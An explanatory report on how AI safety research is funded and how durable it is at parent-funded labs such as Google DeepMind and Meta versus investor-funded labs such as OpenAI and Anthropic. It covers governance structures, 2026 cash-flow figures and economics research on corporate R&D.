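# AI safety research funded by profitable parent companies and by investors

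## Who pays for AI safety research, and what durability means

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm through misuse, ordinary faults, or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. Universities, charities and government institutes do some of it. Much of the rest happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, because they have both the models and the chips needed to study them. These companies fund safety research from the same accounts as their products, and their leaders decide how much it gets.

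Google DeepMind and Meta's AI units are parent-funded labs, meaning each is part of a company whose profits come mainly from another business, in both cases advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are investor-funded labs, which paid for their growth mainly by selling shares or debt that converts into shares. People disagree about which arrangement better supports research that may take a decade to produce useful results, if it ever does.

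### The companies and their owners

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, and the lab has no outside shareholders of its own. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies on safety, recorded each lab's legal form. It listed Google DeepMind as part of a public for-profit company and Meta as a public for-profit company. Neither has a special legal purpose or a separate body to guard one. Meta's share plans of October 2026 preserve the voting control of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026).

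OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Since October 2025 that subsidiary has been a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them, although it held only 26% of the shares at the time of the change, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. Microsoft's share had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices throughout the company. Under the new arrangement every Foundation director except the committee's chair also took a seat on the company's board, so largely the same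 people sat on that board and on the one that oversees it.

Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. It joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. In its prospectus, the document a company files with regulators before selling shares to the public, it calls its structure "novel". A single special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Another gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to elect and remove four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The firms that supply or distribute Anthropic's technology mostly hold non-voting shares. Public shareholders control neither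 the general vote nor the board majority, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out.

Outside investors in OpenAI and Anthropic do not have enough votes to end a research programme. They can still put pressure on the companies by refusing to buy new shares or by selling the ones they have.

Microsoft pays for its own AI work with money from cloud computing and software, and is also a large shareholder in OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI grew on investors' money, then gained a parent company when it merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the lab's change of name in July 2026, five months after the merger.

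| Lab or company | Who has paid for its AI work | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent, mainly out of advertising profits | Alphabet's board and management |
| Meta's AI units | Meta, mainly out of advertising profits | Mark Zuckerberg, through his voting shares |
| OpenAI | Investors, and increasingly its own customers | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board |
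| Anthropic | Investors, and increasingly its own customers | The co-founders, with a majority of general votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a majority of the board |
| Microsoft | Microsoft, out of cloud and software profits | Microsoft's board and management |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Investors until early 2026, SpaceX since then | SpaceX, under Elon Musk |

### Three kinds of work under one name

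Companies and journalists use the word "safety" for at least three kinds of work, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion about who has cut what.

Responsible AI deals with the present harms of AI products, such as bias, loss of privacy and injury to users. Suppose a company sells a model that ranks job applications. A responsible AI team might give it pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name, and measure whether it ranks names common in one ethnic group lower. If it does, the team has found a fault in a product customers already use, and the company can try to fix it this quarter.

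Release safety work is the testing and safeguarding a company needs to do before it launches a particular model. In the weeks before a launch, testers trained in biology might try to get the model to give usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Engineers then build a filter to catch such answers, and the testers attack the filter. The work has a deadline and a clear product, which is a model the company feels able to ship.

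Long-horizon safety research is work on controlling or understanding future AI systems, and nobody expects it to improve a product soon. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, is one example. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. A researcher can train a second network to break those lists into recurring patterns and look for patterns that appear whenever the text concerns a recognisable idea. The researcher can then strengthen or suppress one of those patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers hope eventually to use this work to detect a model that conceals its aims. Few customers are asking for that ability, and no product launch depends on it.

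These kinds of work grow and shrink for different reasons. A company that launches more models needs more release testing, almost whatever its managers think about the long-term future. Responsible AI work tends to grow and shrink with scandals, lawsuits and regulation. Long-horizon research has no such outside pressure to sustain it, and a manager can postpone it for a year without anything visibly going wrong. The same company can therefore close a fairness team, hire more pre-launch testers and leave interpretability untouched, all within a few months. Readers of an accurate headline about cuts to "the safety team" could not tell from it what had happened to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Similarly, if management moves ten interpretability researchers to pre-launch testing, the number of safety staff stays the same, although the long-horizon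 programme may have lost most of its people.

Work can start as long-horizon research and end as product engineering. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on human judgements of its behaviour, partly as a step towards AI that does what people want. About five years later, a method derived from it helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. Once work becomes product engineering, its budget is probably secure and funding it no longer requires patience. A project's classification depends on what the company expected of it when it paid for it.

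### Four tests of durability

Here, a safety programme is durable if it keeps its people, computing power, freedom to publish and influence through a downturn, a product race or a change of leader. A programme can lose any one of these four and keep the others.

Staffing is the easiest part of durability to observe, though headcount can mislead. A team that replaces its founders with recent graduates stays the same size but has much less knowledge. Departures and the reasons people give for them matter as much as the total.

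Compute, meaning the chips and machine time used to train, study and run AI models, is harder to see from outside. Researchers without it can still do theory but cannot run experiments on the models that matter most. When a company's total compute is growing, "keeping" a safety team's compute could mean keeping either the same amount or the same share. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At a company growing at that pace, a safety team could receive twice as many chips as the year before while its share of the total fell by half. That may not matter to researchers who study small models and already have all the machine time they can use, but those who need to test each new frontier model will fall behind.

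Freedom to publish matters because outsiders cannot check or build on work they never see. A company may have a decent reason to withhold a paper, for example if it would teach readers how to defeat a safeguard. It may also withhold a paper because the findings make a product look bad. It is difficult for outsiders to tell which reason applies.

Influence on releases, meaning whether a finding by safety researchers can delay, change or stop a launch, is the hardest to observe and arguably the most important. A lab could do well on every other count, with a well-paid safety group that has plenty of chips and publishes admired papers, and still release exactly the products it would have released anyway. A small group that can veto releases might matter a great deal even if it looks weak on every statistic. Much of the evidence comes from former employees, who have their own reasons for the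 stories they tell.

A safety programme's durability is far easier to judge from how managers treat it under pressure, such as when computing chips are scarce or a rival has just launched something better. Growth while money is plentiful and competitors are far behind shows only that the company can afford research.

Funding risk is the chance that safety work shrinks because the organisation runs short of money. Reprioritisation risk is the chance that it shrinks because management moves resources elsewhere, even though the money is there. The distinction is important when choosing between a parent company and investors, because a large bank balance protects only against funding risk.

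### The case for a rich parent, and the case against

Those who favour funding from a profitable parent company point to the fundraising cycle. A young company that spends more than it earns has to raise money from investors every year or so, and its managers must show growth before each round. Long-term research can't show growth that quickly, so it struggles to compete for staff and chips with teams that can. If a round fails, the whole company has to shrink. OpenAI's position in late 2026 partly supports this concern. The company was using up cash faster than planned and seeking new capital from investors who had grown hesitant after Anthropic's flotation, according to *OpenAI verbrennt 45 Milliarden Dollar* (2026), a German stock-market article that relays reports from The Information and The Decoder. OpenAI had not confirmed the figures, and the article also says it had a large cash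 reserve, so the company was under pressure but hardly in an emergency.

A parent such as Alphabet, by contrast, can pay researchers out of profits that don't depend on AI making money. People who make this argument usually add that a safety group costs so little compared with those profits that headquarters has no reason to cut it. That last step seems to me weaker than the rest, because a small group is also easy to remove.

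 A budget too small to bother headquarters is also one that headquarters can cancel without any effect on the accounts.

The opposing case is that a diversified parent has little to lose by cutting safety research. Shareholders bought Alphabet and Meta mainly for their advertising, and such companies have many other priorities. Their revenue would not change if they lost their alignment researchers. A parent-funded lab usually has no independent board to object, so management can reassign a team at will. An investor-funded lab that made safety its founding promise has more to lose, since some of its staff joined because of the promise and some of its customers believe it. It may also have a legal structure meant to hold it to that promise. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's Trust as a way to let the board put long-term safety ahead of short-term commercial pressure. On the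 day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep investing in alignment and interpretability and said that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

A promise is easy to make when the money arrives, however, and some doubt the mechanisms meant to enforce it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the AI companies, argues that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he considers "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the protection at Anthropic depends mostly on the founders' convictions and will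 last about as long as they remain there.

The two arguments are compatible. Defenders of the rich parent are talking about funding risk, and their opponents are mostly talking about reprioritisation risk. A parent could easily reduce funding risk while increasing reprioritisation risk. The two sides disagree about which risk has done more damage to safety research in practice, and settling that requires looking at each company's record. If most of the losses occurred while there was plenty of money, a rich parent protects against the smaller risk.

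### Categories that are starting to blur

The distinction between parent companies and investors as sources of funding was clearer a few years ago. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn large revenues. The Straits Times reports that Meta and Alphabet, which used to pay for their expansion out of cash, have also turned to selling shares. A parent that needs outside buyers for its stock is slightly exposed to the fundraising cycle from which it was supposed to shelter its researchers.

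The companies also own and supply one another. Google has a large stake in Anthropic, and both Alphabet and Microsoft bought shares in the private sale that accompanied the flotation, according to The Tech Portal. Bishop reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) that OpenAI brings Microsoft more revenue than either Xbox or search and advertising. Part of Microsoft's income therefore depends on OpenAI continuing to raise and earn money, so a bad year for investor-funded labs would also hurt at least one of the parent companies.

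SpaceX is the oddest case because its AI lab, xAI, is hard to describe as funded by an unrelated business. The merger gave xAI a parent, but AI supplied just over half of that parent's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the AI revenue came from renting computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Alphabet, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). The division into parent-funded and investor-funded labs fits the years before 2026 much better, when advertising paid for DeepMind and for Meta's researchers, and investors covered most of the costs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

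## How steady the money is at Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Cash is a better guide than profit to whether a company can pay its researchers next year, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years of its use, while the company has to pay the builders now. Operating cash flow is what a business takes in from customers minus what it pays for wages, electricity and other running costs. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which at these companies mostly means data centres and chips. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. A company with positive free cash flow can pay for everything it does out of its own business, while one with negative free cash flow has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

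The argument for having a rich parent company fund AI safety research largely assumes that the parent has positive free cash flow. Alphabet and Meta both reported negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash between July and September, and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, according to Arab 48's *"ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026). Free cash flow was therefore about minus $9.1 billion. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), this was the second negative quarter in a row, and analysts expected free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027. Alphabet still made a net profit of $26.2 billion, and it raised far more than it needed to cover the gap by selling $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion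 of new shares.

The gap will probably widen. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects spending to rise much further in 2027.

Advertising supplied $82.0 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion revenue, a little under two-thirds. Google's business chief, Philipp Schindler, said that growing use of AI mode in Google's search engine had slowed the growth of search advertising more than the company expected, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab 48. Google's own AI products could therefore weaken the advertising that pays for DeepMind. Google's cloud business, which rents out computing and sells AI services, is making up some of the difference. Its revenue doubled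 in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. This growth helps Alphabet's finances but makes its income depend more on demand for AI.

Meta is in a similar position on a smaller scale. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported operating cash flow of $32.8 billion, capital expenditure of $34.9 billion and free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion. Free cash flow had been $10.6 billion a year earlier and had not been negative for more than a decade, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Meta held $82.5 billion in cash and securities and owed $80.9 billion in long-term debt.

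A lab that relies on a parent company for money is also exposed to the parent's lawsuits, and Meta faces large legal bills unrelated to AI research. In August, it agreed to pay up to $18.6 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general about social media and teenagers' mental health. In October, a judge ordered it to pay New Mexico another $25 billion in a case about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*. Together, the two exceed half of Meta's cash.

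A profitable parent company can tolerate large losses for years. Meta has used advertising profits to sustain Reality Labs, its division for headsets and smart glasses, and expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. Few outside investors would pay for losses of that size in a young hardware company. But Meta expects to reduce the losses to about $15 billion in 2027 as it moves investment to other priorities, "primarily AI".

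### What became of Meta's share sale

Meta's reported plan to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares grew to $97.5 billion on 27 October 2026, but the company had not received most of that money by then. The plan's three parts pay out at different times.

When Meta (2026) announced the price of its $12.5 billion sale of preferred shares, it expected to complete the sale on 29 October. The shares pay a 6.5% annual dividend, which costs Meta about $810 million a year, and turn into ordinary shares in August 2029.

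Another $25 billion comes from a forward sale, an agreement to deliver shares later at a price fixed now. Banks borrow 40 million Meta shares from their current owners and sell them to investors at $625 each. Meta receives nothing at first. By 19 November 2027 it must issue 40 million new shares to the banks, which pay it about $24.9 billion, subject to some adjustments. The banks can then return the shares they borrowed. If Meta's share price collapsed before the banks paid, the company would still have a claim on most of the money.

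Meta plans to raise the remaining $60 billion by selling shares gradually at market prices after its new non-voting Class C shares start trading, which it expects in early 2027. Reuters reported in late October that the company had not settled the timing or terms. The amount could shrink or disappear if investors lost interest in AI over the winter.

### Anthropic before and after its flotation

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It had raised $141.1 billion, and on 30 June it held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so most of its investors' money was still unspent. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. An amended filing in November reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

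Even so, AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50* describes the company as unprofitable under standard accounting rules. Both descriptions can be right, because operating profit leaves out interest and changes in the value of financial instruments, and a company can profit in one quarter but lose money over the year.

Anthropic's shares went on sale in November at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold stock, according to Hindustan Times. The banks that managed the sale have an option to buy another $12.2 billion of shares. Private investors put in a further $26 billion, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). The private money, Anthropic's part of the public sale and its June cash add up to roughly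 $237 billion, if its cash changed little between July and November.

AP reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. The company also had $6.2 billion of debt, which it called "substantial" in its filings, though this is small compared with its spending commitments.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is not publicly traded and does not publish quarterly accounts, so estimates of its finances come from press reports. A German stock-market article on OpenAI's need for capital gives an unconfirmed figure of $45 billion for the company's cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income.

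OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in a single quarter, according to Infobae. At that rate, it would pay this one supplier $40 billion a year.

According to AP, OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027. Until then it relies on private investors, lenders and customers. A listing would give it access to many more buyers, but several other companies would already have asked them for money. SpaceX's flotation raised $85.7 billion, Alphabet increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion in June, Anthropic raised $107 billion in public and private sales, and Meta plans to raise $97.5 billion. Together, these come to about $375 billion.

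### If outside money stopped

If these companies could no longer borrow or sell shares, dividing each one's cash by its monthly shortfall would give an estimate of how many months it could keep paying its bills.

At its third-quarter pace, Meta spends $2.1 billion a quarter more than its operations bring in, or $3.5 billion more after paying its dividend. At the higher figure, its $82.5 billion would last about six years. But Meta plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026 and had spent a little over $85 billion by September, which leaves $50 billion to $60 billion for the last three months. If it kept spending at that pace and its operating cash flow didn't change, the money would last nine to thirteen months. This estimate is slightly low because Meta expects higher revenue in the fourth quarter. The legal bills would shorten the period, while the preferred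 shares and the forward sale would lengthen it by nearly as much.

Alphabet raised $41.1 billion by issuing debt and shares in the third quarter. That would cover its shortfall for about 14 months at the third-quarter pace, or four to six months at the pace its fourth-quarter plan implies. Alphabet also had savings from earlier years, so it could cover the shortfall for longer.

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, so its day-to-day business seems to have roughly covered its own costs, although operating profit does not include spending on new equipment. If every customer left, its $237 billion would cover compute bills of $70 billion a year for nearly three and a half years, ignoring wages. Without the November sales, Anthropic could have covered them for just under two years.

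| Company | Money counted | At the latest pace | At the planned or contracted pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $41.1 billion raised from July to September, without older savings | About 14 months | Four to six months |
| Meta | $82.5 billion in cash and securities | About six years | Nine to thirteen months |
| Anthropic | About $237 billion, including the November sales | No operating shortfall in the second quarter | Nearly three and a half years of compute bills with no revenue |
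| OpenAI | Reserve not published | One year for each $45 billion in reserve, if the reported burn is annual | Not known |

These numbers misleadingly make Anthropic look safer than the parents. Alphabet and Meta fall short because they choose to build so much. Alphabet could have closed its third-quarter gap by cutting capital expenditure by 18%, and Meta could have closed its own, dividend included, by cutting 10%, without either company having to dismiss any researchers. The test for Anthropic assumes that it loses all its customers, which is much worse than anything assumed for Alphabet or Meta.

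Fixed contracts make those cuts harder. Alphabet had $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than six years of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter pace. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) puts Meta's commitments at $454.5 billion, while Reuters puts them at about $825 billion. The Reuters figure probably includes agreements that the other leaves out, such as leases that have not started. Depending on the figure, Meta would need between three and a half and just over six years of operating cash flow to meet its commitments.

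Anthropic's $900 billion in commitments equals about 20 years of revenue at its January to September 2026 pace, and the company also has to pay its staff out of that revenue. Even if it could spread everything due after the first year over another ten years, it would owe $83 billion a year, almost twice what it was taking in. The business therefore has to keep growing very quickly. This is possible, since it grew thirteenfold in a year, but by signing these contracts Anthropic is betting that customers will arrive on schedule. AP thinks Anthropic has ample cash for now but would use it up quickly if it could not raise more soon.

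Some commitments are less firm than they look. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of its computing clusters, up to $45 billion in all, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice, it would owe roughly $3.75 billion for those 90 days. The clause protects Anthropic's cash, but it also makes its supply of machines less certain because SpaceX can leave too. It is hard to tell from a company's total commitments how much it could cancel in a bad year, and that amount may matter more than the total.

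### When the parents own part of the investor-funded labs

Some of the outside money at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the profits of other large technology companies. Between 2023 and 2025 Amazon lent Anthropic $8.0 billion, and by mid-2026 this debt was converting into non-voting preferred shares. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors takes the figures from Amazon's quarterly report and adds that Amazon had an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. Amazon also agreed to give Anthropic a line of credit that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing power and ends 30 months after Anthropic's flotation.

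Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells it much of the computing power that the investment helps to pay for. Anthropic can use some of that computing power to study its models. Profits from online shopping or cloud computing would then be paying for interpretability research at a company Amazon doesn't control. Google is also both a shareholder in Anthropic and a supplier. According to InterCapital, Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to supply Anthropic between 2027 and 2031 with enough of Google's own AI chips to draw about 3.5 gigawatts of electricity. Microsoft likewise owns part of OpenAI and supplies it with cloud computing.

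This support is limited. Amazon's $8.0 billion is less than 6% of what Anthropic had raised by the time it filed its prospectus, and most of the rest came from investors who have no advertising or cloud business to fall back on. Some of what a supplier invests also returns to it as payment for computing, so the investment can add to both companies' reported growth without bringing much new money into the industry. Reuters reported similar concerns about circular money when the chipmaker Nvidia said it would put $3 billion into Meta's share sale, since Meta is one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

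The parents have also taken on some of the labs' risk. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, after gaining $10.7 billion on them a year earlier. CNBC attributed the loss to Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Alphabet's net profit fell by a quarter as a result, although its main business had become more profitable. The loss took no cash out of the company. But the Anthropic stake is a weak reserve for hard times, because a slump in AI would cut its value just when Alphabet might want to sell it.

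### How much of the gap remains

Funding risk used to differ greatly between labs with profitable parent companies and labs funded by investors. By late 2026 all four companies needed outside money to build as fast as they wanted, and Anthropic had enough cash to survive for years without selling more shares.

Alphabet and Meta still have an advantage over the other two. If investors stopped buying tomorrow, Alphabet's operations would still bring in about $42 billion a quarter and Meta's about $33 billion, most of it from businesses that existed long before the current demand for AI. Both could stop expanding and keep operating. Anthropic could do so only if its customers stayed and its suppliers released it from some contracts. Available reports suggest that OpenAI is the most exposed of the four, because it spends more cash than it takes in and has not yet sold shares to the public. The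 gap in financial steadiness between the parent companies and Anthropic has therefore narrowed a great deal, and the gap with OpenAI much less.

For safety research, the remaining gap may be smaller than these sums suggest. A company that employed 100 alignment researchers at $1 million each would spend $100 million a year on them. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter averaged that much about every four hours, and Anthropic has committed to spend that much on compute about every half day over the next year. None of these companies would need to lay off such a team to stay solvent. A shortage of money would more likely limit the researchers' access to chips, because a company that had to delay its data centres would have to decide who could use the chips it already had.

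## What economics has found about research inside large firms and start-ups

Economists have studied for decades how large companies divide money internally and how this affects research. Their evidence comes from oil companies, chemical makers and drug start-ups, but it bears on whether a small research group is better off with a rich parent company or with investors.

### How headquarters divides the money

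A company with several businesses has an internal capital market, in which the units pass their earnings to headquarters and request budgets, and headquarters decides which requests to grant. Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein argue that headquarters, because it owns the units, monitors them more closely than a bank would monitor a borrower and can more easily put a struggling project's assets to another use. Headquarters' ownership also weakens managers' incentives to start new projects.

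Shareholders can gain a lot from this arrangement. In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, Stein (1997) built a theoretical model in which headquarters creates value by "winner-picking", moving money from weaker projects to stronger ones. For example, if two businesses each raise $50 million on their own, and one turns each dollar into $1.50 while the other turns it into $1.10, together they produce $130 million. A headquarters that raises the same $100 million and gives it all to the better business gets $150 million. Stein's result holds even if the chief executive mainly wants to run a large company, because at any given size, a more valuable company is more enjoyable to run. The model also implies that headquarters may pick winners better when it oversees a small, focused set of projects.

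Winner-picking is bad news for long-horizon safety research, which has no return to show when headquarters ranks the requests.

A unit can also lose funding because another of the company's businesses is in trouble. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used the sharp fall in oil prices in 1986 as a natural experiment. He compared capital expenditure at oil companies' non-oil businesses with the median in their industries, and found that these businesses cut significantly more. The cuts fell mostly on units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985, and nearly every safety team is subsidised in the same way.

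Lamont believed the parents had run short of cash. In *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (1997), the Federal Reserve economist Schnure checked the accounts of the 26 companies and concluded that most had not, and that many probably saw fewer investments worth making. Cash flow rose at six of them in 1986, and seven others cut spending by far more than their cash flow had fallen. As a group they held $31.5 billion in cash and securities, more than their capital expenditure for the year, and over half of them bought back their own shares. If Schnure is right, the episode is weak evidence of funding risk and looks more like reprioritisation risk, since companies with plenty of cash cut back their side businesses.

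### When weak divisions get too much

Headquarters doesn't always put money where it will earn the most. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, tried to explain why strong divisions often seem to subsidise weak ones. Their model has outside investors, a chief executive and two division managers. Each manager divides his time between useful work and improving his bargaining position, for example by accepting needless speaking engagements that attract job offers. The manager of a weak division loses little by neglecting useful work, so he spends more time improving his bargaining position.

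The chief executive then has to persuade him to stay. He stays if

w + γV ≥ G

where w is his cash pay, V is what his division will produce with the capital it receives, γ is the small fraction of V that he enjoys as status and perks, and G is the value of his best outside offer. The chief executive can raise w or give the division more capital, which raises V. Investors would prefer her to pay cash, but she would rather keep that cash for other uses and pay him with a bigger capital budget. If φ is the fraction of the company's output that she enjoys herself, the last dollar invested in the strong division can produce up to 1 + γ/φ times as much as the last dollar in the weak one. When γ and φ are equal, that is twice as much. The waste is greatest when the divisions differ widely and the chief executive has little personal stake in the company's value.

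Scharfstein and Stein cite some evidence for this pattern. Shin and Stulz found that investment in one part of a diversified company depended on the cash flow of unrelated parts, and that units with the best opportunities did not get priority for the money. Scharfstein found that conglomerates' investment followed opportunities more closely when top managers owned more of the company. Chevalier objected that divisions of conglomerates may simply differ from the independent firms they are compared with. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein answered this objection by following the same divisions before and after they left their parents, and found that investment tracked opportunities much more closely afterward.

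The favouritism that bothers shareholders could protect safety research. A safety team is a very weak division financially, but a well-known scientist with offers from rival labs might bargain for computer chips that a headquarters strictly picking winners would never grant. In this model, a scientist or team has no bargaining power if the company wouldn't mind losing them, however good their research.

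### Research after a takeover

A parent company's effect on research is hard to measure because companies choose what to buy. A conglomerate may buy a laboratory just after the laboratory's best discovery, and the decline that follows would have happened anyway. Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, dealt with this by comparing firms acquired in friendly mergers with firms whose mergers fell through. He read news reports on each failed deal and kept only the deals that had collapsed for reasons unrelated to the target's research, such as the 1987 stock-market crash. He measured novelty by how often later patents cited each firm's patents.

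After conglomerates acquired them, the firms' research became about 60% less novel relative to that of firms whose deals had failed. Firms acquired by similar businesses showed no such fall, which suggests that diversification caused it rather than the upheaval of a merger. The fall was larger when the buyer already moved money actively between its divisions.

Inventors left both groups of firms at similar rates. Most of the decline came from inventors who stayed, and the average inventor's impact fell by more than half. Seru's explanation is that researchers know far more about a novel project than headquarters does. Researchers who fear losing their budget have reason to slant what they report, and managers who expect this are reluctant to back novel projects. According to the paper's abstract, conglomerates with more novel research tend to decentralise their research budgets, which fits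 this explanation.

Acquirers seem to have made up for some of the loss by forming more alliances and joint ventures with other firms, and Seru found no difference in market or accounting performance between the two groups. Koh, Wang and You (2020) confirmed the decline at acquired firms but found that research productivity rose at the acquirers and at the combined companies. Shareholders may therefore profit from a merger that makes the acquired laboratory less original, and the parent company would have little financial reason to restore that originality. This evidence applies only loosely to safety research, because safety researchers mostly publish papers and seldom file patents.

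For anyone assessing a parent-funded lab, Seru's most useful finding is that the inventors who stayed after an acquisition became less productive. A parent could keep everyone on an acquired team and still see its research decline, which headcount would not show.

### Bell Labs and the retreat from science

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, is the usual example of patient research paid for by a business protected from competition. A team led by William Shockley invented the transistor there in 1947. AT&T had a regulated monopoly over most American telephone service, so no competitor could undercut it by not employing scientists, and its customers in effect paid for the laboratory through their phone bills.

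That protection ended in 1984, when an antitrust case forced AT&T to give up its local telephone companies. Over the following two decades, Bell Labs lost much of its science as its owners looked for savings. In 1996 AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs as part of Lucent, a new telephone equipment company that had to compete for orders. Lucent's sales collapsed when the telecoms boom ended in 2001, and its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, largely withdrew from basic physics research in 2008.

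Bell Labs is only one laboratory, so its success is limited evidence that a monopoly's profits produce great research. Noahpinion's *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs* points out that nobody has settled how much of that success came from the lab's organisation and how much from historical luck.

Other large companies also pulled back from research, often without having lost a monopoly. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, describe how IBM turned its research towards commercial uses in the mid-1990s and Xerox spun off its Palo Alto laboratory in 2002. DuPont closed its central laboratory in 2016, after 113 years. In the 1960s that laboratory had published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. A former research director at IBM told Arora and colleagues that the company had played down a Nobel-winning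 discovery, the scanning tunnelling microscope, because it feared investors would sell its shares.

In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) matched 452,297 scientific articles to 4,068 American listed companies that did research between 1980 and 2006. Publications per firm fell by about 20% a decade, or a little over two-fifths across the period. Established firms' output in the most influential journals fell by more than 30% a decade. Some of the overall decline came from new companies that published little, but companies with established research programmes also cut back sharply.

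The evidence mostly suggests that companies were doing less research, rather than just publishing less of it. Stock-market valuations and takeover prices implied that scientific ability had become worth less to the companies that had it, while patents kept their value. New patents still relied on science as much as before, and the science was just as recent. Science therefore remained useful to society but became less profitable for the company paying for it. Universities and start-ups had become good sources of ideas, and competitors could exploit discoveries they hadn't funded. Apple and Microsoft, for instance, made far more than Xerox from the graphical user interface that Xerox's laboratory had invented.

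An earlier version of the study, *Killing the Golden Goose* (2015), links the decline to global competition and to companies narrowing their range of businesses. This seems at odds with Seru, who found that diversified companies damage novel research, but both can be true. A company with many businesses has more places to use an unexpected discovery, so it has more reason to pay for science. But if its units compete every year for one central budget, the scientists may avoid the risky projects that lead to such discoveries. The best parent would then be a diversified one that keeps its laboratory's budget out of that competition.

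Arora and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that research inside a company survives only if management protects it from the business divisions' short-term targets, because research projects run for years and have few milestones that outsiders can understand. But managers also fear creating a laboratory with no connection to the business, so this protection tends not to last.

### Research paid for by investors

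Investor-funded research has a different weakness, because its funding rises and falls with the stock market. In *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), Brown, Fazzari and Petersen estimated how research spending at listed American high-technology companies responded to cash flow and to money raised by selling shares between 1990 and 2004. Both had large effects at young firms and little effect at mature ones. The effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s.

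Share sales and research budgets might both rise because scientists have found something promising. The contrast between young and mature firms makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, since both worked in the same industries and would have seen many of the same opportunities. The study supports the worry about fundraising, at least for companies without large reserves or an established business.

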